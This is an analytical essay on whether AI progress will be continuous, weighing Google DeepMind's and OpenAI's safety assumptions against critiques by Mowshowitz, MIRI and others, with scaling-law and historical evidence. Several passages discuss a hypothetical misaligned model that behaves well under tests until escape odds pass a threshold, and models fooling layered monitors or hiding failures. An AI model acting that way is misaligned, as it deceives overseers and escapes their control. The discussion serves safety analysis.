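Shah and colleagues distinguish two ways the current approach to AI might end. If it stopped producing progress, much of their research would lose its relevance, but the danger would also shrink, so they expect the plan to fail "relatively gracefully". If a new approach replaced it, they would have to reconsider the whole strategy. The new approach could also bring new research problems and a very different rate of progress, which would undermine their reasons for expecting continuity.

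However, Google DeepMind defines the current paradigm broadly, to include any system built by scaling up compute and data, using learning and search, and improving the algorithms that make these efficient. This covers reasoning models and AI agents. A radically better training method could therefore cause a jump without counting as a change of paradigm, so Google DeepMind's statement about reconsidering its strategy would not apply.

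Shah and colleagues do not name a measurement that would show the assumption of approximate continuity to be false, so two researchers at the company could see the same surprising result and disagree about whether the assumption behind the plan still holds.

### Mowshowitz's objection and Shah's later account

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Google's Safety Plan* praises the company for stating its assumptions openly but calls this one "scary as all hell". Mowshowitz accepts that large jumps have been rare in other technologies and that it is reasonable to plan mainly for continuous progress. But he is not confident that progress will stay continuous, and he expects more jumps once AI systems are improving AI. He also asks how large, frequent or general advances would have to be to break the assumption, and how heavily the company relies on it.

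His examples of past jumps, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are not strong evidence against the assumption as Google DeepMind defines it. He describes them as relatively discontinuous "at least from the outside perspective", but outsiders don't see the intermediate models or the inputs. Shah and colleagues use an estimate that GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. A big improvement may have been on trend for that increase in compute.

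Mowshowitz makes a stronger argument when he asks for a second plan, for use if an experiment at Google DeepMind suddenly produces a far more capable system. He characterises the existing plan as pushing "the big red alarm button". Even that requires someone to have decided who may push it, when they must, and what happens next. Time would be short and the pressure not to push it would be great, so he wants strong commitments in advance. He doesn't expect the second plan to be as detailed as the main one. His argument holds even if jumps are unlikely, because a rough emergency plan takes little effort compared with the damage it might prevent.

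He also objects that capability can grow continuously while behaviour changes abruptly. Imagine a misaligned model that would gain 1 unit of whatever it is pursuing if it escaped human control and lose 4 if it were caught trying. With a probability s of success, the attempt is worth making when

s − 4(1 − s) > 0

or when s is above 80 per cent. If each new version raises s by a few points, tests of ability will show steady progress. Tests of behaviour will show a well-behaved model at 78 per cent and could then miss the change entirely, because the version at 82 per cent would make its attempt only when it had a real opportunity.

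Shah conceded much of this on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that an AI might do nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed, and that safety methods developed on weaker systems have to keep working past that point. He still expects many of the underlying problems, such as the difficulty of overseeing a more capable system, to appear early enough for researchers to make progress on them. That is a reason to start work early, but it can't show that the methods will still work when a model first has a real chance of escaping control.

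Shah sees another source of abrupt change in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Small differences there can have large effects, so one version may be much more inclined to misbehave than the last. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, lists this in his summary as the exception to Shah's scepticism about testing before launch. Approximate continuity is an assumption about abilities only, so a company can estimate what a new model is able to do from the previous one, but it has to test the new model to learn what it is inclined to do.

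Mowshowitz also criticised the decision to defer some risks. He suspects that Google DeepMind is already wrong to think goal drift is a long way off. He also argues that a company can see a risk coming and still start work on it too late. If researchers recognise a danger one year ahead but need three years to develop a safeguard, the warning that continuity provides comes too late. Shah and colleagues agree that someone should pursue research that takes longer to produce results, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI, but they leave it out of their own plan. Mowshowitz doubts that universities have the speed or resources to do this research and thinks Google is well placed to take it on.

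Shah was no less confident in the assumption eight months after the paper, in an interview that Wiblin dates to 4 December 2025. Asked whether a model might suddenly be far more capable than its predecessor, he said this seemed "pretty unlikely" because AI development had so far been fairly smooth. He restated the assumption in almost the same terms as the paper.

He disagrees with Mowshowitz about committing to a response in advance. He argued on 80,000 Hours that research changes too quickly for that. For example, many researchers had wanted to train models on more writing about alignment a few years earlier, but by 2025 they preferred to filter it out. He would rather have well-informed people, including outside auditors, judge each case as it arises. His own team can only advise. If he thought a model was unsafe, he would raise it with his manager, Anca Dragan, who could recommend against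 launching it, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule them both.

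## OpenAI's contrast between a discontinuous and a continuous world

OpenAI writes that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series. The company describes a world that fits each view and gives opposite advice for the two.

In the discontinuous world, a company can learn little about AGI from today's systems, so it can only practise for the moment AGI arrives. It handles each weak model with far more caution than seems necessary in order to build good habits, whether or not that particular model could hurt anyone.

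In the continuous world, the next system resembles the current one, so a company learns how to make the next one safe by watching how people use and misuse the current one. This requires a released model, so OpenAI concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Holding a model back therefore hurts safety as well as revenue, because the company knows less when it builds the next one.

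Progress could fall between these two worlds. It could be continuous for twenty models and jump at the twenty-first, or it could be continuous throughout but too fast for anyone to apply the lessons of one model to the next. The advice for the discontinuous world is also narrower than it needs to be. People who expected a sudden takeoff generally wanted to work out the theory of alignment in advance, which is different from practising caution on weak models. A company that doesn't know which world it is in could mix the two approaches, releasing most of its models while rehearsing for a sudden jump in capability.

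### What OpenAI leaves unsaid

OpenAI doesn't define "continuous", and calling AGI one point in a series doesn't clarify the term, because any sequence of models is a series, even if the tenth is a thousand times more useful than the ninth. Usefulness also differs from capability. A model whose abilities rise smoothly can suddenly become useful when it gets reliable enough for people to trust it with a task. Google DeepMind ties its assumption to inputs, but OpenAI ties its own to neither inputs nor calendar time, so it's unclear whether two years of progress in two months would count as continuous.

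The company doesn't explain why it changed its mind either. The nearest thing to evidence is its remark that models "have been growing in usefulness steadily over the years". Steady progress in the past doesn't show what will happen once AI systems do much of the research. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was unconvinced for a related reason. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between releases, and that some of OpenAI's future systems could differ greatly from their predecessors.

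OpenAI does not name an observation that would reverse its view. It ends the page by saying it is open to being wrong about how progress will unfold. Its more specific remark about updating its approach in response to evidence is about a different belief, that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence. If a new model turned out far more capable than expected, employees could disagree about whether it proved that the world is discontinuous or was the next step in a continuous series.

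### From a preference to a premise

OpenAI had changed its mind at least two years before it published the page. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post from February 2023, it already called the first AGI a point along a continuum of intelligence. OpenAI does not say when its view changed, but if GPT-2 is an example of the old view, the change happened between 2019 and early 2023.

The role of continuity in OpenAI's argument changed between the two documents. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition to AGI is "better than a sudden one", and it wanted to release successive systems partly to make the transition gradual. People would experience AI for themselves, and governments would have time to regulate it while the stakes were fairly low. The company hoped to avoid situations in which humanity gets only one attempt. By 2025 it was treating continuity as a fact about the world that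 makes deployment safe. If progress starts to look abrupt, a company that wants a gradual transition has a reason to slow down, while a company that has assumed one has a plan made for different circumstances.

The 2023 post also contains warnings that OpenAI left out of the later page. OpenAI wrote that AI able to speed up its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that began slowly would probably be quick in its final stages. It thought that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. Many people at the company thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then take off slowly, partly because they thought an early arrival would make coordination easier.

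OpenAI was more willing to consider giving up continuous deployment in 2023 than in 2025. In its 2023 post, it promised to change its plans if the balance between benefits and harms shifted, and listed three dangers that could shift it: helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. In 2025, it considered a similar case, in which a model's risks become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, and promised to work hard to reduce the risks so that people could still have the benefits.

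Altman's later remarks are harder to fit into either world. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it was so far much less weird than one might expect. This is close to the continuous view, since the takeoff had begun without a single dramatic moment. He sounded more worried on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, which Newsweek covered in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Altman said he was not very confident that people could start full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for them, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. He considered such limits more important than a rule that everybody gets to use a model before OpenAI uses it for automated research. Iterative deployment depends on something like that rule, because a company can't learn much from public use of a model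 that has already helped to build its successor.

OpenAI's chief scientist writes about both capability jumps and steady progress. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) looks back at the three years since OpenAI's first promising results with reasoning models and expects "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few. He also writes that, over several years, AI keeps getting more intelligent as developers scale it to larger computers. The two statements are compatible if a jump means a large gain over several years, in line with the growth in compute. But he describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, so OpenAI can't always predict what the next model will be like. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence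 becomes relative to people.

### GPT-2: practice or iterative deployment?

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs before lapsing into non sequiturs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a smaller version. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the company said it was concerned that people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It let a few news outlets try a demonstration and released the full model months later. According to Nolan, many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

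OpenAI now cites this episode as an example of how a company behaves if it believes in the discontinuous world. Brundage, who was closely involved in discussions about the release, asked what part of the decision rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous and answered, "None of it." He says that OpenAI shared lessons at each stage of the release and that many security experts thanked the company for its caution.

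The reason OpenAI gave in 2019 supports him, because it was about what people might do with existing technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that critics were demanding that OpenAI immediately let anyone download the full model, which it could not have reversed. The feared harm never came, but a company releases a model in stages to find out whether it causes harm while the company can still turn it off.

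OpenAI's example doesn't show that the caution came from a mistaken theory of progress. Some of Brundage's colleagues may have supported the staged release because they expected AGI to arrive suddenly and wanted to practise for it, but OpenAI offers no evidence of this.

The company has also revised its account of the episode. In the version that Mowshowitz quotes, belief in a discontinuous world leads to a level of caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of current systems, and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. In the current version, safety lessons come from treating those systems with "outsized caution", and OpenAI "initially didn't release" GPT-2. The version that Mowshowitz quotes must be earlier, because Nolan was already quoting "outsized caution" on 7 March 2025 and those words are still on the page. It could be newer only if OpenAI had replaced the current text and then restored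 it. OpenAI therefore made the change within days of posting the page.

The new wording is more accurate, since "initially" reflects the fact that OpenAI eventually released GPT-2. It also presents the caution more favorably, as a source of lessons. But OpenAI still attributes the caution to a belief in discontinuity, and Brundage disputes that attribution.

Brundage's larger worry is about the standard of proof. He thinks the passage makes concerns look alarmist and suggests that a company should keep releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. GPT-2's harmlessness is a poor argument for that standard. Suppose an unnecessary delay costs 1 unit and releasing a dangerous model costs 100. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, a delay that would prevent the harm is worth making when

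100p > 1 − p

or when p is above about 1 per cent. A company following this rule would delay many models that turned out to be harmless, and it would be right to do so.

OpenAI does say elsewhere on the page that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, and that it tries to develop safeguards for dangers still far from deployment. That is a good answer on preparing safeguards, but it leaves open how much evidence OpenAI would need before delaying a release.

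### ChatGPT: harm or lesson?

OpenAI compares the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblot. People who expected continuous progress saw the release as a chance to learn about AGI safety, while those who expected discontinuous progress saw it as a setback for safety.

One can think the release did harm without expecting a discontinuity. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) argues that even a harmless chatbot leaves alignment researchers less time to finish their work if it speeds up AI. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which left them eight years instead of twenty. The post calls that revision something of an overreaction, but its argument holds even if the speedup is smaller.

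Mowshowitz likewise thinks ChatGPT's main effects had little to do with whether progress is continuous. In his view, ChatGPT set off a rush of interest in AI and spending on it, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. He adds that competitors can learn by imitating a released model, and that releasing models as soon as they are ready encourages others to do the same.

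OpenAI's comparison captures part of the disagreement. Suppose a release teaches safety researchers what would otherwise have taken them three years to learn, but also brings AGI two years closer. The researchers are a year better off if the lessons carry over to AGI, but two years worse off if AGI is too different for the lessons to apply. If the release instead brings AGI four years closer, they are worse off either way. Continuity affects how useful the lessons are, but someone who believes progress will be continuous can still think that the release shortened the time to AGI too much.

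In February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI named the acceleration of an unsafe race as a possible downside of deployment, but its 2025 discussion of ChatGPT doesn't mention the problem. OpenAI could reply that a later start would have left the public and governments less prepared for what came next. That may be true, but it doesn't address alignment researchers' shortage of time.

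### OpenAI's hedges

OpenAI qualifies its optimism in several places. It is cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will produce well-behaved models without special effort. It also says that insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. This last caveat affects the main attraction of the continuous world, which is that lessons carry over from one system to the next. If they carry over only in part, a company has to know which ones still hold, and it may not find out until it has tested the new model.

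OpenAI already faced this problem in practice when it published the page. In the paragraph that introduces iterative deployment, the company says it is navigating the "new paradigm" of reasoning models, and that what it had learned from ordinary chatbots was not definitive for them. OpenAI wants to study these models through real-world use, which is consistent with its approach but means releasing them before the lessons are complete.

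If a model became too risky for the public, OpenAI might deploy it only in constrained environments or to trusted users, or even keep the AI to itself and release the tools or technologies it develops. OpenAI's wording doesn't limit these options to models that are dangerous because criminals could misuse them, so it could also keep using a model it suspected of being misaligned, under tight restrictions, and publish the results of the model's work.

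These options would make a risky model easier to contain but would weaken two of the benefits OpenAI expects from iterative deployment. A few vetted users would discover fewer kinds of misuse than millions of ordinary users, and the rest of society would have no chance to adapt to models that the company kept to itself.

### The response published by MIRI

MIRI published a response to OpenAI in a series where each author speaks only for themselves. The author welcomes OpenAI's invitation to critics but accuses the company of "doublespeak" about the pace of change. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to be more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s. The author reads OpenAI as expecting AI to cause this change within a few years while also suggesting that the transition will be gradual and manageable.

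The author considers two meanings of "continuous" and finds that neither fits the prediction of centuries of change in a few years. If it means that progress follows the existing trend, the prediction is odd, because such rapid change would require something new, such as recursive self-improvement. If it means slow and gradual, the prediction contradicts it. The author suspects that OpenAI has a public-relations problem because it often does things that would be dangerously misguided by its own earlier standards, and so has to say that it has changed its mind about something.

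OpenAI has a good reply to the charge that it contradicts itself. It expects AGI to start having a transformative impact within a few years, but it doesn't say how long the transformation will take. The comparison with the 1500s describes the eventual result, which could be decades away.

But whether learning from releases is practical depends heavily on how long the transition takes. Suppose the world goes through 500 years' worth of change in fifty years and OpenAI releases one major model a year. Ten years' worth of change then happens between releases. If the transition takes only five years, that rises to 100 years' worth. OpenAI's wording allows either length, so its statement is consistent but gives little reason to think the transition will be manageable.

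The MIRI author's other main complaint is that OpenAI reverses the burden of proof. OpenAI calls its first principle "embracing uncertainty" and treats safety as a science, learning from deployment. The author compares this to a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, both of which cited scientific uncertainty to play down a danger. The author argues that if nobody knows whether superintelligence would kill everyone, the company building it has to show that it won't, and the obvious response is to wait until someone knows how to build it safely.

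OpenAI also relies on its own unproven idea that more capable AI will help to align superintelligence. The author points out that pushing AI towards the level at which it could solve alignment also pushes it towards the level at which it could cause a catastrophe. Continuity helps this plan only if AI reaches the first level before the second. Suppose that, on the invented index from earlier, AI can solve alignment at 140 points and becomes catastrophically dangerous at 150. A company that advances 5 points at a time will land between the two, while one that jumps 30 points may skip the safe interval. If the danger starts at 130, small steps only give the company a better chance of noticing that it should stop. Nobody knows where either level is, or whether they are different.

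According to the author, OpenAI also leaves out difficulties that it has acknowledged before. OpenAI cites its June 2022 research on using AI to point out flaws in AI-written text as an example of a safety method that improves with more capable models. But a year after that research, it announced that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because humans could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The company also now recommends secure containment for autonomous systems, though Altman wrote in 2015 that he was not very optimistic about such measures except against accidental errors.

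The author overstates OpenAI's position in one respect. OpenAI says it learns from deployment "rather than just" from theory, which leaves room for theory, and it also plans to test models in secure environments before releasing them. It admits that its hope for AI-assisted alignment is unproven. Pachocki gave a stronger answer to the demand for proof in 2026, when he argued that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI from elsewhere. If other developers will go ahead anyway, waiting is risky too, and a company can reasonably ask whether waiting or proceeding is less dangerous.

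But that argument is about competition and would apply equally in a discontinuous world. It also isn't evidence that OpenAI's method will work. Pachocki himself thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### Mowshowitz's critique

Mowshowitz is more sympathetic. He calls OpenAI's five principles very good and supports iterative deployment "at the current margins", with proper precautions. But he expects phase changes, points at which the existing safeguards stop working or no longer match the threat, though not a single step from nearly useless AI to AI that improves itself. He thinks OpenAI is far too confident that there won't be any phase changes.

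He thinks there have been several already, and adds two to the examples in his critique of Google: o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Deep Research, a tool that carries out research tasks for the user. These have the same weakness as his earlier examples as evidence of discontinuous progress. He says they "feel like" plausible cases but doesn't compare them with a trend in compute or anything else.

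His argument about the future doesn't depend on those cases. He expects safety methods to fail at about the time failures become much more dangerous, because greater capability causes both. Removing people from a process could also have an abrupt effect. Suppose a job has ten equally long stages and AI can do nine of them almost instantly. A person still has to do the tenth, so the job takes a tenth of its original time. When AI learns to do that stage too, the job takes almost no time. The last gain in ability may be no bigger than the ones before it, but it removes the last point where a human would have noticed a problem.

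Mowshowitz also doubts that OpenAI's layers of defence would fail independently. If a model's safety training failed and four further independent layers each stopped 90 per cent of its harmful actions, one harmful action in 10,000 would get through. But a model clever enough to fool the tests may also fool the monitors, and Mowshowitz thinks the extra layers might amount to a single additional chance to catch it, in which case one in ten would get through.

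OpenAI can reply that this is where gradual progress helps most. If models improve slowly, one of them will probably learn to get past the weakest layer while the others still hold, and the company can repair the defences before the next model arrives. After a large jump, all the layers could fail together. This reply works only if the company notices the first failure, which is harder if the model benefits from hiding it. Mowshowitz accepts that layers are useful against misuse and against strange but innocent errors, where nothing is trying to defeat all of them at once.

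He would accept iterative deployment only if a company used it in part "to figure out when to stop". Waiting for obvious harm won't work, because when progress is exponential, anyone who refuses to act too early will act too late. OpenAI can fairly answer that it tests models before and after release, sets criteria for deployment in its Preparedness Framework and may restrict access to risky models. It could use those measures to decide when to stop releasing a model to the public, but they are less useful for deciding when to stop building more capable ones.

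Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI deploys iteratively mainly because it is good business. He thinks the safety argument currently supports iterative deployment too, but regards that as essentially a coincidence. A commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it would give OpenAI a strong reason to keep releasing models even if the safety argument stopped supporting it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when that had happened, because OpenAI hasn't said what would change its mind about continuity.

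## The evidence offered in 2025 that large jumps are rare

Shah and colleagues make four claims in support of approximate continuity: large jumps are rare in technologies that people work hard to improve, general AI ability has not jumped so far, individual skills very rarely go from guesswork to near-perfection in one step, and the arguments for expecting future AI to be different are unconvincing. They call the evidence "relatively robust" but urge caution because no theory rules out jumps. The scaling studies they cite predate the first reasoning models.

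### Technological history

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year and employ thousands of researchers to make general AI more capable. Shah and colleagues expect an effort this large to divide into many streams, each working on its own subproblem. If progress requires solving every subproblem, a breakthrough on one achieves little until work on the others catches up. If solutions to different subproblems can substitute for one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and good and bad luck partly cancel out. Researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so an insight that transforms even one subproblem becomes harder to find.

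How much luck cancels out depends on how independent the streams are. If there are n streams, each with progress that varies by σ, and any two have a correlation of ρ, their average progress varies by

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

With 100 independent streams, the average varies only a tenth as much as a single stream. If the streams have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, the average varies about half as much, and adding more streams barely reduces the variation. A better network design or training method would speed up nearly every stream at once, so the argument is weakest for the discoveries most likely to cause a general jump.

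Bottlenecks don't always keep progress smooth either, because overall performance can leap when the last one disappears. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how this happened with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed for an ocean liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no plane could cross the ocean non-stop until 1919, and the one that did was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Sixteen years of gradual improvement in planes showed up in the Atlantic speed record all at once. An AI might similarly get better at programming and planning for years but remain useless for long projects because it can't notice its own mistakes. Once it learned to notice them, its other skills would all become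 useful for those projects together.

AI Impacts counts the flight among ten events that clearly put a technological trend more than a century ahead of schedule. The others include the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the first intercontinental missile. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found such a jump in 12. It had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats that proportion as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The average trend had a clear hundred-year jump about once in a thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than the researchers' earlier work had suggested, "though still not that common".

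Google DeepMind relies on this low base rate, but it is limited evidence for the company's assumption, for two reasons. First, a tiny annual chance of a hundred-year jump is little help in estimating the chance of a three-year jump, which could be enough to overwhelm a safety team that plans a few months to a few years ahead. Second, AI Impacts measured progress against calendar time, whereas the assumption is about progress relative to inputs. The project that built the first nuclear weapons cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, so part of that jump may reflect a surge in inputs. Where inputs grew steadily, however, smooth progress over time does suggest smooth progress relative to inputs, and the many trends without a break support Google DeepMind's assumption.

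Some of the exceptions fit the idea that heavy effort makes progress smoother. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, because it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, which people rarely pursue for its own sake, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Chess programs, which compete directly on playing strength, had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018, and particle accelerators had none either.

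But AI Impacts never tested whether greater effort makes jumps less likely, and Grace lists this among the questions still to answer. High-temperature superconductors are a case against the idea. Physicists had been finding materials that conduct electricity without resistance at gradually higher temperatures since 1911, and their leading theory seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 a new ceramic superconducted at more than 90 degrees, which AI Impacts counts as a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

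Many jumps were followed by faster progress. Fifteen of the trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this observation was made quickly and needs checking. If it holds for AI, a company that has just experienced a jump should expect faster progress while its safety team is still catching up. Google DeepMind's plan can withstand occasional surprises but not a series of them.

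### Broad benchmarks

A language model learns to predict the next fragment of text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, typically along a curve of the form

L = E + λ × C^(−η)

where C is compute, E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and λ and η are constants that researchers estimate from small models. Shah and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues that found smooth trends of this kind over six orders of magnitude. A smooth loss curve is useful for planning a training run, but it doesn't tell a company what the model will be able to do.

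Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen that predicted scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. When Owen extrapolated total scores over a tenfold increase in compute, the errors were as large as 20 percentage points. Errors of that size are consistent with an absence of huge jumps, but they make the forecasts a poor basis for planning safeguards, because a model forecast to score 60 per cent might score 40 or 80.

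Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, made much more accurate predictions. They trained 104 models on three collections of text, the largest with 6.9 billion weights. To forecast a model's performance, they first predicted its loss from its compute and the ratio of data to weights. They then converted the loss into an average error rate:

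error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are constants estimated from smaller models. The formula predicted the largest model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train that model.

Gadre and colleagues' choice of tasks limits what this result can show about jumps. From a set of 46 tasks, they kept only those on which a model with 154 million weights scored at least 10 points above chance. This excludes skills that appear only in larger models, which a safety team most needs to anticipate. They report that adding tasks on which their models were close to guessing did not invalidate the results, but they left for future work harder tests, such as MMLU, at a level where models do well on them. Their largest model also used about 3,500 times less compute than GPT-4, based on the estimate in Google DeepMind's paper.

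Averages can also hide large prediction errors and sudden jumps on individual tasks. For one of the three collections of text, the predicted average error was off by 0.14 per cent of its true value, while the prediction for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was off by 80 per cent. If a model's score on one of 17 tasks jumped from 5 to 95 per cent, the average would rise by only about five points. A smooth average is good evidence that a model's abilities are not all jumping together, but a single dangerous skill could still appear suddenly.

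Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for a general ability behind the scores on eight benchmarks. They compared 77 publicly available models from 21 families, where a family consists of models of different sizes trained in much the same way. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. A single combination, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three accounted for about 97 per cent. Within each family, this general score S rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

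S = θ × log(C) + ν

Shah and colleagues note that the pattern extends over five orders of magnitude. This pattern is their best evidence for continuity because it links general ability directly to an input.

But the constants θ and ν differ between model families. A developer that finds a better way of training gets new constants, and the formula doesn't limit how much better they can be. Also, if most skills depend on a common factor, a jump in that factor would improve most of them together, so a model's weaker skills might not limit the harm from a sudden gain as Google DeepMind expects.

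The record is also short. If every tenfold increase in compute carries the same chance p of a general jump, the chance of seeing no jump in five increases is (1 − p)⁵, which is still 5 per cent when p is 45 per cent. Five increases without a jump therefore can't rule out even a fairly high chance of one at the next increase. Many model families went through similar increases, which adds some evidence, but they used similar methods and so are not independent tests. Google DeepMind needs the historical base rates and the theoretical arguments, as well as the absence of jumps so far, to conclude that a jump is unlikely.

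### Sudden gains on single tasks

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Shah and colleagues took this definition from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues and accepted that the literature contains many examples. But they found that most of the reported gains were 50 percentage points or less.

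The evidence offered in 2025 includes two cases in which a model went almost all the way from guessing to mastery. One was GPT-3 on MAWPS, a collection of mathematical word problems, after an increase in compute of more than tenfold. The other was GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time rather than by its outcome. That task was not typical, because it came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The gain also came with a roughly tenfold increase in compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

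Large gaps between models can make smooth progress look sudden. Ruan and colleagues filled in some of these gaps by combining results from many model families. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model.

This is encouraging for a company that increases compute in small steps. But a company that goes straight to ten times the compute will still get a model with an ability its last one lacked, even if the curve between the two is smooth. Shah and colleagues reply that such large increases over existing models are rare, though they do happen.

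Schaeffer and colleagues offered another explanation in 2023, which Google DeepMind uses to argue that most dramatic cases of emergence are artefacts of measurement. Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p²⁰. That chance is about 1 per cent when accuracy per step is 80 per cent, 12 per cent when it is 90 per cent, 36 per cent when it is 95 per cent, and 82 per cent when it is 99 per cent. As accuracy per step improves gradually, the exact-answer score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A measure that gives partial credit, such as the number of corrections the answer needs, shows steadier progress.

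Multiple-choice tests can create jumps in a different way, as Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out in 2024. A model might assign a probability of 30 per cent to the right answer on a question with four options. If it assigns 40 per cent to one of the wrong answers, it gets the question wrong. If it spreads the remaining 70 per cent evenly over the three wrong answers, each gets about 23 per cent and the model gets the question right. Its score goes from zero to full marks although the probability it assigns to the right answer hasn't changed.

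Shah and colleagues concede that these explanations may not help their case, because people often care about the measure that jumps. For example, someone who needs a working program may have no use for one with only 19 of its 20 parts correct. They also suspect hindsight bias, since researchers tend to find the smooth measure only after the ability has appeared. In Astral Codex Ten's account of his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky similarly argued that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know what they should have been measuring.

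The measurement argument can still help a company that knows the relevant task in advance. The company can track accuracy per step, which changes gradually, and calculate when the whole task will become feasible. But the calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the company forecasts 95 per cent accuracy per step and is off by up to two points, the model's success rate on the 20-step task could be anywhere from 23 to 54 per cent. The company also has to know how many steps the task has and whether the model's mistakes are independent, which is much harder for a cyberattack than for an arithmetic problem.

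More thorough testing gives earlier warning. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will probably score zero on a test of 100 attempts, but should succeed about ten times in 10,000. Researchers can follow this success rate from one model to the next long before models become useful at the task. This works only for tasks that today's models occasionally complete, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that better measurement is not yet a complete solution.

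Later research has moved closer to forecasting performance on individual tasks. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the standard curves for loss could not accurately describe task performance, so they split the forecast into two steps, with an intermediate prediction based on the model's size and the amount of training data. Work like this makes surprises on known tasks less likely, but it can't forecast a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test.

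### Arguments that AI will be different

A low rate of large jumps in the past would offer little reassurance if AI were especially prone to them. AI Impacts surveyed the arguments that it is and found none convincing, though it regards the question as open.

Shah and colleagues take threshold effects most seriously. An AI's reasoning might become coherent enough to unlock many new abilities at once. They compare this to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The technique helps only models above a certain size, because below that size answering directly works better. But performance with the technique improves smoothly as models grow. Shah and colleagues say other technologies also have thresholds yet rarely improve in jumps, so they expect the effect on AI to be minimal.

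History supports them less than they suggest. Four of AI Impacts' ten clear hundred-year jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and two of those four, the 1919 flight and the 1957 missile, happened when a technology first had enough range. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so, as Grace points out, anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and planes could have foreseen a huge jump in the record. Thresholds can therefore cause large jumps that people can predict if they know which trend to watch, but nobody yet knows what to plot for an ability as vague as coherent reasoning.

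AI Impacts has an economic answer to threshold arguments. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the new gun will be far better but also far more expensive. The jump in speed therefore brings no jump in value for money. AI Impacts presents this mainly as a theoretical argument, though the case of nuclear weapons supports it. However, the danger a bomb poses to a city depends on its power, whatever it cost, and the danger from an AI that can break into a power grid likewise depends on what it can do.

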